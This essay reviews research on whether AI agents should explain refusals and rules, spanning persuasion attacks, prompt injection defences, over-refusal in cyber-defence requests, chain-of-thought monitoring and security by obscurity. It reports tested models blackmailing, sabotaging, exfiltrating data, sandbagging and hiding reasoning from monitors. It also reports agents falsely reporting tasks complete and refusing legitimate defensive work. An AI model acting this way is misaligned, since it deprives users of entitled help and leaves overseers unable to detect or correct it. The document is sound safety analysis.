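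If stating reasons made agents easier to persuade, these agents should have been vulnerable at these points, and they weren't. That is weak evidence, though, since Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt, and several people failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Doug and Mira's success was also shakier than it looked, because they confirmed their owner's identity by asking the account that the email said was stolen. Still, Ash gave in to some people and resisted others, and it gave reasons in both kinds of case, so explaining itself does not seem to have made the difference.

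### An experiment that could settle it

This evidence shows that people and models can persuade agents, but not whether explanations make agents easier to persuade. A first step would be to show attackers the same refusals with and without the reasons, as suggested earlier.

That comparison is complicated because both the persuader and the agent read the stated reason. The persuader can plan a reply to it, and the agent sees it again at every later turn. Having stated a reason might make the agent more consistent, or it might commit the agent to a position it can't defend. An experiment that only compared agents with and without stated reasons couldn't separate these effects, which could cancel out.

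An experiment could separate the two effects. The agent would write a reason with every refusal. The experimenter would then decide at random whether to delete the reason from the persuader's copy of the conversation, and separately whether to delete it from the agent's copy. That gives four versions of each conversation. Comparing persuaders who saw the reason with those who didn't would measure the disclosure gain, and comparing agents who saw it with those who didn't would measure the effect on the agent. A fifth version, with a plausible but false reason in the persuader's copy, would check whether the true reason helps or whether any extra text does. To test stated values, the experimenter could give the persuader the agent's own principles, another model's principles or none.

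Splitting refusals in this way is practical. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) already does it for training, comparing models trained on refusals that contain only a statement of refusal, only a rationale, or both. The experiment wouldn't need to be enormous either. Suppose reasons raise a persuader's success rate from 30% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

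(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353 conversations.

Conversations on the same topic tend to turn out alike, so a careful experimenter would run more, but the Wharton researchers ran 126,000.

### Reasons as protection

Reasons might also make an agent harder to persuade. If the refund agent is told only that claims over $200 go to staff, it may approve three $150 claims for the same broken table. An agent that is also told the rule's purpose, which is to have a person review large losses, has grounds to send all three to staff. It may also be better at telling a real exception from an invented one.

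The best evidence for this view comes from training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used tests in which an AI agent in a fictional company can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

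They then generated new examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved acceptably in both sets of examples, so the explanations probably account for much of the difference. But the instructions used to produce the better examples also encouraged honesty and deference to people, which may account for some of it.

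A third set of examples bears more directly on new cases. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave considered advice, so the assistant was never tempted itself. Training on this set worked as well as training on one 28 times larger that closely imitated the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

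"Reasoning" in the paper means the explanation that a user would see, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning trace. The paper therefore studies the kind of self-explanation that might help an attacker. But no attacker reads the explanations in these tests. The temptation comes from the situation, and nobody argues with the model after it declines. Kutasov and colleagues list adversarial testing as future work.

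A developer can also train a model on reasons without having it recite them to every customer, so the benefit in training doesn't settle how much a deployed agent should say. Researchers could test whether an agent that understands its rules can explain them without becoming easier to persuade by running the four-version experiment on two copies of a model, one trained with reasons and one without.

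## What explanations give users and overseers

If a deployed agent didn't explain its decisions, attackers would have less information, but so would everyone else who deals with it. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, distinguish what different people need from an explanation. People affected by a decision need a justification they can act on, developers need traces of the agent's steps so they can find faults, and auditors need evidence they can reproduce.

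### Correcting a mistaken refusal

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 requests that students sent to language models during the contest. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 291 of them (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

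The models refused most often where help mattered most. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. Wording also made a large difference. The table compares requests with and without terms that attackers also use, such as "exploit" or "payload", and with and without a claim of authorisation, such as the student saying they were on the defending team.

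| Requests compared | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related terms | 11.2% refused | 30.5% refused |
| Claim of authorisation | 11.6% refused | 21.8% refused |
| Claim of authorisation, in requests with attack-related terms | 28.7% refused | 50.0% refused |

A student who gets a refusal with no reason given will naturally explain who they are and why they need help. In this contest, such explanations were associated with more refusals. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model may answer a request it previously refused, and the paper reports no test that resent the same requests unchanged. Still, knowing what triggered the refusal would have given the student a better idea of what to change.

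The same knowledge would help an attacker posing as a student. The models were refusing defenders because their requests resembled attacks, so any hint about how to reword a request would help both groups. The study can't show whether explanations would help defenders more than attackers. It counted refusals with and without explanations together, so it shows the harm done by wrong refusals but not how much of that harm an explanation would undo.

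The 12.2% figure is also probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, and in a check of 200 responses, this method flagged 50% as refusals while human reviewers flagged 35%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely.

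Wrong refusals may do more harm to the work of automated agents than to that of students, who can do it by hand. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that an agent might fail at the refused step and still report the task as complete, which leaves its owner with an exposed system and no reason to check it.

Users also want to know when a model has refused. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter queries or steer the model to avoid helping with the development of frontier models, and would not tell the user. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a massive negative reaction. A user whose request triggers the classifiers now sees that the older Opus 4.8 is answering instead. Users objected even though the limit was narrow and Anthropic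 had disclosed it in general terms, so developers who deploy a system like ProAct, which gives fake answers to suspected attackers, may face similar objections.

### Checking what a company told its model

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that someone changed Grok's system prompt in the early hours of May 14, and that on May 16 xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

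xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports two further promises. Extra checks would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which is what had just happened, and a team would watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

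Before xAI published the prompts, one of the few accounts of the change came from Grok, which generated replies saying it had been instructed to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and work it into unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that Grok is not a reliable source, because language models often make things up. xAI did not disclose who made the change or exactly how the model was altered. A published prompt at least gives outsiders a text that the company stands behind.

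Readers of a published prompt still have to trust that the model receives the same text. An employee who gets around the review process could change the running prompt and leave the public copy alone. Prompt extraction has a legitimate use here, because anyone who recovers the running prompt can compare it with the public copy. Publishing prompts also doesn't ensure that they are good. xAI later had to reverse changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist answers.

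According to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts in May 2025. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own Claude apps. A shop that builds a refund agent on Claude writes its own prompt, so customers can't learn about a $200 refund limit from what Anthropic publishes.

No study seems to have compared attack success rates on these chatbots before and after companies published their prompts. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because companies keep changing their models and other safeguards. The prompts of many commercial products had also leaked already, so attackers may have learned little from publication. The newest Claude and Grok models were among those that did not reveal the secret code in the Nevan study. This suggests that a company can publish its own prompts and still build models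 that protect other people's, though it doesn't show that publication did no harm.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Suppose the refund agent pays out $150. The payment looks the same in the shop's records whether the agent acted on a clear photo of a broken table or on instructions planted on a courier's web page. The reasoning trace might show which one led to the refund, and the shop can read the trace even if customers never see it.

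The best-known argument for reading traces is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. The paper recommends further work on automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. The operator could then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have a person review it.

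Part of their case rests on how these models are built. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as text and reads it back. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. On easier tasks a model doesn't need the trace, but it may still tend to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues regard this tendency as useful but less dependable.

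Models often write down what they are doing. A model that has fallen for a prompt injection, for example, may note in its reasoning trace that it is transferring money because a website told it to. But Korbak and colleagues caution that if a task doesn't need much reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model is behaving well.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) discuss a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

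#### Detection with and without the trace

OpenAI measures the value of a trace by asking a second model questions about what an agent did. This monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean². If TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor detects and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears, then

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

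A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Guan and colleagues designed these tests in 2025 and found that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI found the same for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for much smaller models that run text through the same layers several times.

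However, Astra's traces were less useful than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were shorter and more often empty, and they left out evidence that the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, though in some tests the difference came from the scoring method. In one test, both models secretly sent out confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

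OpenAI also tested Astra when it had a reason to hide. In most of these tests, OpenAI instructed the model to misbehave, so they measure what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do.

| What Astra did | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy server, with no mention of monitoring | Caught every attack | Caught every attack |
| Attacked the decoy after learning that a monitor read its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every attack |
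| Sabotaged a copy of OpenAI's systems and tried to hide it | Missed more than for GPT-5.6 Sol | Missed almost none |
| Answered questions badly on purpose and hid it | Caught less than 11% | Caught almost none |

The third row's "almost none" refers to a monitor that OpenAI built for that test and allowed to raise many false alarms. OpenAI's production system sometimes did not rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team. The bottom row, on deliberately bad answers, does not fairly compare the two kinds of access, because the monitor that read everything was the first layer of that production system, while the one that read only the reasoning specifically targeted this behaviour.

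Reasoning was more useful to overseers than actions in the ordinary tests, but less useful in the sabotage tests. These results are compatible because a model with nothing to hide explains itself in its trace, while its actions can be ambiguous. A model that is trying to hide sabotage can leave it out of the trace, but still has to carry it out. Deliberately answering badly is harder to catch because a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

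Astra did fail at one kind of concealment. OpenAI had it secretly solve hard maths problems during a programming job, and chose problems that it could solve only by reasoning at length. A monitor with access to everything detected the secret work every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary text, which supports the argument about working memory.

That argument applies to fewer tasks than it did, though, because models can now do more without a written trace. In tests that OpenAI reports, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems that take about 31 minutes with a 50% success rate. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in the trace. In traces of roughly a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed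 instructions about the form of its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling their own reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon's traces harder to monitor than those of past models. DeepMind also found that the traces were still legible and that, after accounting for length, the model was no better at controlling them than past models were at controlling theirs.

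OpenAI has responded by monitoring more. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now checks all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

#### Should users see it too?

None of this requires showing traces to customers. Korbak and colleagues considered making traces visible so that users could report problems, but made no recommendation for or against it. If the public can read the reasoning, a developer has legal and reputational reasons to train it to look harmless. Such training could teach the model to leave bad intentions out of the trace while still having them, which would make the trace less useful to overseers.

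This concern doesn't involve attackers, but it is another reason to hide reasoning traces, alongside the single-digit average gain that attackers got from visible reasoning in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment. However, hiding traces also means that fewer people can check a developer's account of its own model. Davies and Bearman would give raw traces to qualified outsiders instead of to everyone. Summaries are a poor substitute for traces if they are missing, as up to 80% of them were on long simulated cyberattacks during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra.

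### What the law requires

In the European Union, an operator's duties to explain come mainly from the AI Act of 2024. The Digital Omnibus changed several of the Act's dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or with AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
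| Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and essential services | Record-keeping, human oversight and information for users, among other duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I | The same kinds of duty | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Explaining an individual decision to the person it affects | Originally 2 August 2026 |

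The law firm DLA Piper gives the two later dates. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* describes Article 50's transition period. Companies whose content-generating systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the requirements for AI-generated content.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) comes closest to a right to an explanation. A person can ask for one if an organisation based a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure.

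It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act before December 2027. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply that day. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those in Annex III now start in December 2027.

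None of these provisions requires an operator to show every user a model's raw reasoning. If a bank rejects a loan application that an AI system has scored, it could meet the terms of Article 86 by explaining in a few sentences that the system produced a score, that an employee made the final decision, and that two missed payments counted most. A raw reasoning trace might not be clear enough to comply. The refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop's main duty under the Act would be to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI.

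### How accurate explanations are

Everything so far assumes that an explanation is roughly true. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a reasoning trace can fail to reflect what a model computed:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, but the words don't describe that computation.
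- The model hides information in its choice or order of words.

Each failure needs a different test. For the first, researchers add something to the question that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. For the second, they alter or remove parts of the trace and check whether performance drops as it should. For the third, they reword the trace, because a model that relied on the exact words will then do worse. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of these tests.

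OpenAI ran the first kind of test on Astra with questions about health. Adding the patient's own opinion to a question shifted Astra's answers, but the trace often gave a reason that looked independent of that opinion. This happened more often with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even in longer traces. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A user could therefore get a more honest account than an overseer who read only the reasoning.

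Small looped models showed the opposite pattern in several examples from *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. The final answer stopped mentioning the hint that had influenced it, while the reasoning still explicitly linked the hint to the answer. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites results from MonitorBench, a test in which monitors did worse when a hint mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. A planted sentence that supplies a conclusion may therefore leave less evidence in the trace than one that changes how the agent works through the task.

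#### Predicting what a model will do next

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient described in a few lines had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

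If *A* is the share of correct predictions without explanations and *B* the share with them, the improvement as a fraction of the room for improvement is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points and removed 11% to 37% of the errors made without them. Raising accuracy from 70% to 78%, for example, would remove 8/30 of the errors, or about 27%. Using reasoning traces instead of explanations led to the same conclusions.

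To look for signs of self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues also had other models, some of them stronger, explain the same answers. The models' own explanations consistently led to better predictions than the other models' explanations did. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack, which is more than one would expect from Grok's account of its instructions.

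Some explanations misled the predictors. All five guessed wrong on 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The rates were about 13–15% for the smallest models and 6–9% for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models in the comparison. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

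People benefit from explanations as well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had human participants and two judge models predict a model's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations improved the predictions of both the people and the judges. The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points, and the stronger one gained about 15 because it already predicted well without them.

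Hong and Roth also compared step-by-step reasoning with short justifications that the model wrote after answering. The short justifications did at least as well on average. With the weaker judge, they produced a gain of 31.5 points, compared with 30.2 for step-by-step reasoning, and with the stronger judge, 15.6 compared with 14.9. The tests used trivia questions and older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But if the result holds more widely, a customer who wants to know how an agent will treat the next claim loses little by getting a short reason instead of the full reasoning.

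Both papers measure how well a reader can predict a model's response to a slightly changed case. A dishonest customer wants to make the same kind of prediction about a refund claim, so an explanation that scores well on these tests is likely to be useful to attackers too.

### Who pays for a wrong explanation

An attacker can check a doubtful explanation by acting on it. Take the earlier example of a shop with eight grounds for refusal, where a customer without any explanation needs 4.5 tries on average to change the right part of the story. Now suppose the agent names a ground, and the named ground is correct with probability *q*. The customer tries that one first. If it was wrong, the customer has wasted one try and needs four more on average to find the right one among the other seven. The expected number of tries is

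*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5 − 4*q*.

The customer needs 1.4 tries on average when explanations are right 90% of the time and 3 when they are right half the time, compared with 4.5 without explanations. Explanations stop helping only when they are no more accurate than picking one of the eight grounds at random.

The shop's staff are in a worse position. If they read 1,000 explanations and 70 are misleading, nothing shows them which 70. Staff who trust every explanation will correct the wrong rule or approve a decision they should have reversed, and may never find out.

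This asymmetry has limits. Each of the attacker's tests uses up an attempt and leaves a record, and someone who plants text on a web page and never sees the result can't test anything. Overseers can also run their own tests. The shop could take a refused claim, change only the detail the agent gave as its reason, and see whether a copy of the agent now approves it. Mayne and colleagues used much the same method, and it would work well for routine decisions.

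It works badly for the cases that worry overseers most, because a one-off act of sabotage may depend on circumstances that nobody can recreate, and a model might behave differently in a test. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning less revealing during a test of monitoring, the monitor detected less of its cheating. OpenAI worries that a misaligned model could use this ability to distort the measurements developers use to decide how far to trust its traces.

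Overseers can protect themselves to some extent by treating incriminating and reassuring explanations differently. If an agent writes that it is sending money because a web page told it to, staff can check the page and the payment. A trace with nothing suspicious in it gives them nothing to check, and its value depends on how often the monitor catches problems. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of harmful actions, an action that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it catches only 11%, the upper end of the range for OpenAI's reasoning monitor when Astra hid its deliberately bad answers, the chance is about 0.9%, barely lower than the 1% before anyone read the trace.

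## When keeping the rules secret protects a system

The shop could keep its $200 refund limit secret or print it on its website. Military planners and software engineers faced a similar choice long before AI agents existed, and most security engineers came to distrust secrecy about how a system works. Some of their reasons apply to AI agents better than others.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher must not need to be kept secret, so that it causes no trouble if an enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that the security of an encryption system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else counts as public knowledge. A key is a secret value, usually a random number, used to scramble and unscramble messages. The mathematician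 Claude Shannon later summarized the idea as "the enemy knows the system".

Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, so a lost key does limited damage, while a design is hard to vary. Second, the owner of a random key can calculate how hard it is to guess, but nobody can calculate the chance that an enemy will guess a design. For example, a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

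Secrecy about a design also keeps out people who might improve it. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier (2004) recalls that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and didn't fix them until researchers began publishing them routinely. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had already turned this into a rule called "open design", quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005). If protection depends on keys rather than on attackers' ignorance, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Engineers call relying on attackers' ignorance "security by obscurity", usually as an insult.

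### Looking for the key in a language model

The refund agent has several secrets, but none of them works like a key.

The shop can change its system prompt in minutes, as it could a cryptographic key, but the prompt is easier to guess because it isn't random. A customer could guess many of a refund agent's rules, and can find the $200 limit by trying amounts and halving the remaining range each time. A wrong guess at a key gives no hint of the right one. Changing a leaked prompt also achieves little if the shop still wants a $200 limit, because the new wording will contain the same rule.

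Many companies also keep their models' weights (the numbers set by training) secret. But the same weights serve many customers, and replacing them means retraining the model. Attackers often don't need the weights anyway, since an attack that works on one model may work on others.

Some defences do give the model a random secret. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) describes a program that puts markers around the user's text so that the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions. An earlier version picked the markers from a fixed pool of 84 pairs, so an attacker could reuse any that leaked. The new version creates a fresh pair for every request. An attacker who knows exactly how the program works still has only about one chance in 2^96 of guessing a marker, and a leaked marker is useless for the next request, so the markers meet both of Princeton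 CITP's tests for a good key.

Attackers did not need the secret markers to succeed. One attack on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 88% of the time with markers from the pool and 38% with fresh ones. On DeepSeek V4 Flash the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the markers worked like a cryptographic key, an attacker without them would almost never succeed.

Even the improvement on Llama may have little to do with secrecy. Dorzhiev and Liu used the same attack text in both tests, and no marker leaked in either, so the attacker never had a marker to exploit. The new markers may have been easier for the model to recognise. The model also repeated its markers every time the user's text contained an instruction to do so.

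Another defence gives a detector model a random string and tells it to repeat the string while ignoring the text it is checking. If the string doesn't come back, the text has presumably taken control of the detector. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found that attackers can get past this check without learning the string. This is possible because the detector has to see the string, and the attacker's text can influence the detector.

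Decrypting a message is a calculation that uses the key, so someone without the key can't read the message. An agent's refusal is learned behaviour, and an attacker can sometimes get past it without knowing any secret. The refund agent's equivalent of a key would have to be outside the model, such as the login a staff member uses to approve a $340 refund.

### What security history means for AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They accept that if a company builds the best defences it can, also hiding how they work can help, because attackers have more to find out. They object to relying on concealment because it creates a false sense of security and, over time, leads to weaker designs. An unpublished flaw still exists, and someone else may find it.

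Hall and colleagues recommend three security practices for AI. The first is for developers to state what a system does not protect against as precisely as what it does. The second is to invite outsiders to look for flaws and agree with them on how to report what they find, which in security usually means telling the developer privately and publishing after a delay. The third is to have public checks, such as regulation or professional standards, on technology that most people can neither understand nor avoid.

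Their main example is anonymised data. Organisations used to publish personal records, including Netflix viewing histories, with the names removed, and researchers repeatedly identified people in them. Experts had raised doubts before, but organisations only changed what they were willing to publish after successful attacks. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about how much a dataset reveals about individuals.

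This is a good argument for letting researchers examine AI systems, but a weaker one for having an agent explain its rules to every customer, since few customers will report a flaw and some will exploit it. The benefit of outside scrutiny also depends on whether the developer can fix what outsiders find. A software company can often correct a bug with a small update, while an AI developer may have to retrain a model to address a new jailbreak and still not eliminate it. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison for AI, because vulnerabilities there are also hard to fix.

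### A rule for designers

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that attackers know a system's rules, but that doesn't mean publishing a weak system's rules is harmless. If the $200 limit exists only in the system prompt, the shop should plan as though every customer knows it, and will probably enforce the limit in software. Until it does, announcing the limit would help dishonest customers.

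The principle is also a standard for testing. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume an attacker knows how a defence works, and they recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in a system. MELON, the defence with a hidden test, shows why designers need this standard. Secrecy gave it some protection, but attackers who knew nothing about it still succeeded three-quarters of the time.

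*Security Through Obscurity*, a CERIAS essay whose author helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity", argues that people now take the slogan too far. Secrecy makes an attacker do more work, and the extra probing, such as the ten claims that narrow down the refund limit, gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. The essay recommends using secrecy, but not as the primary protection. Secrecy can also gain time for a system that eventually fails. British codebreakers attacking Germany's Enigma machine were delayed because they didn't know how its keyboard was connected to its rotors, according to a reference article also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

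Evidence from ordinary software suggests that publishing weaknesses can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that after full public disclosure of a flaw, attacks began earlier and reached more of the possible targets, although the total number of attacks did not change.

Whether disclosure is worth this risk depends on who can use the information. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing a flaw in widely used software helps thousands of companies protect themselves, while publishing a troopship's route helps only the enemy. The refund limit is closer to the troopship's route, because hardly anyone outside the shop could use it to improve the shop's defences. Publishing a flaw in a model that thousands of shops use could help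 many of them protect themselves.

### Disclosure as a game

Suppose the shop can check a refund claim by examining either the photo or the customer's story, but can run only one check per claim. A dishonest customer can prepare to beat one of the checks. The table shows how often the customer succeeds.

| | Shop checks the photo | Shop checks the story |
|---|---|---|
| Customer prepares for the photo check | 60% | 20% |
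| Customer prepares for the story check | 20% | 60% |

If the shop tosses a coin to choose the check for each claim and hides the result, the customer will prepare for the right check half the time. The success rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, whichever check the customer prepares for. An uneven mix would be worse for the shop. If it checked the photo 70% of the time, customers who noticed would always prepare for that check and succeed 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the time.

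This is a Nash game, in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Its solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Here, the equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random with even odds.

If the shop announces which check it will use, the game becomes a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The customer always prepares for the right check and succeeds 60% of the time, 20 percentage points more than when the shop keeps its choice secret.

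The shop could safely reveal that it tosses a coin, though. A customer who knows about the coin but not the result still succeeds only 40% of the time. The example fits Kerckhoffs's principle, with the result of the toss as the key and everything else as the design.

Now suppose the result leaks with probability *q*. The customer's success rate is

*q* × 60% + (1 − *q*) × 40% = 40% + 20*q* points.

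At *q* = 0.9 the rate is 58%, and keeping the check secret improves on announcing it by only 2 points. At *q* = 0.8 the improvement is 4 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,200 public applications leaked their system prompts.

By the same formula, secrecy saves more when the secret leaks slowly and the shop changes it often. Suppose the shop tosses the coin once and uses the same check for 30 days, and dishonest customers need three days to learn which check it is. If claims arrive evenly, 90% of them come after the leak, so *q* is 0.9 and secrecy again saves 2 points. If the shop instead tosses the coin every six days, *q* falls to 0.5 and secrecy saves 10 points. But if customers can learn the check within an hour, tossing the coin every six days saves only about 0.1 points.

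Secrecy therefore helps while the rule is hard to find and the shop can change it, but it helps little once the rule leaks easily. Swire similarly concludes, by a different argument, that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort. An agent that answers every message is easy to probe. The shop also can't change everything it might want to hide. It could switch between fraud checks every week, but honest customers need a stable returns policy.

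### Nine attacks on image classifiers

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) used these two games to measure how much disclosure reduces security. They tested programs that label images, not conversations with agents. The attacks were adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a program choose the wrong label.

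Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks across 181 models on two standard sets of images. The attacker couldn't examine or query the target model, so it altered each image using a stand-in model. The defender chose whether to use a model built to resist such alterations (a "defended" model), and the attacker chose whether to use one as the stand-in. The table shows the average share of images that the target mislabelled.

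| Images | Target model | No attack | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers did better when their stand-in matched the target, so knowing the defender's choice should help them. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much it helps by solving both games for each attack. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the defender's best secret strategy was to use an undefended model at random 21.5% of the time, and the attack then caused errors on 36.07% of images. A defender who had to pick one type of model and announce it would choose a defended one, and the error rate would be 36.41%, or 0.34 percentage points higher.

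The other results were similar. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image set, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

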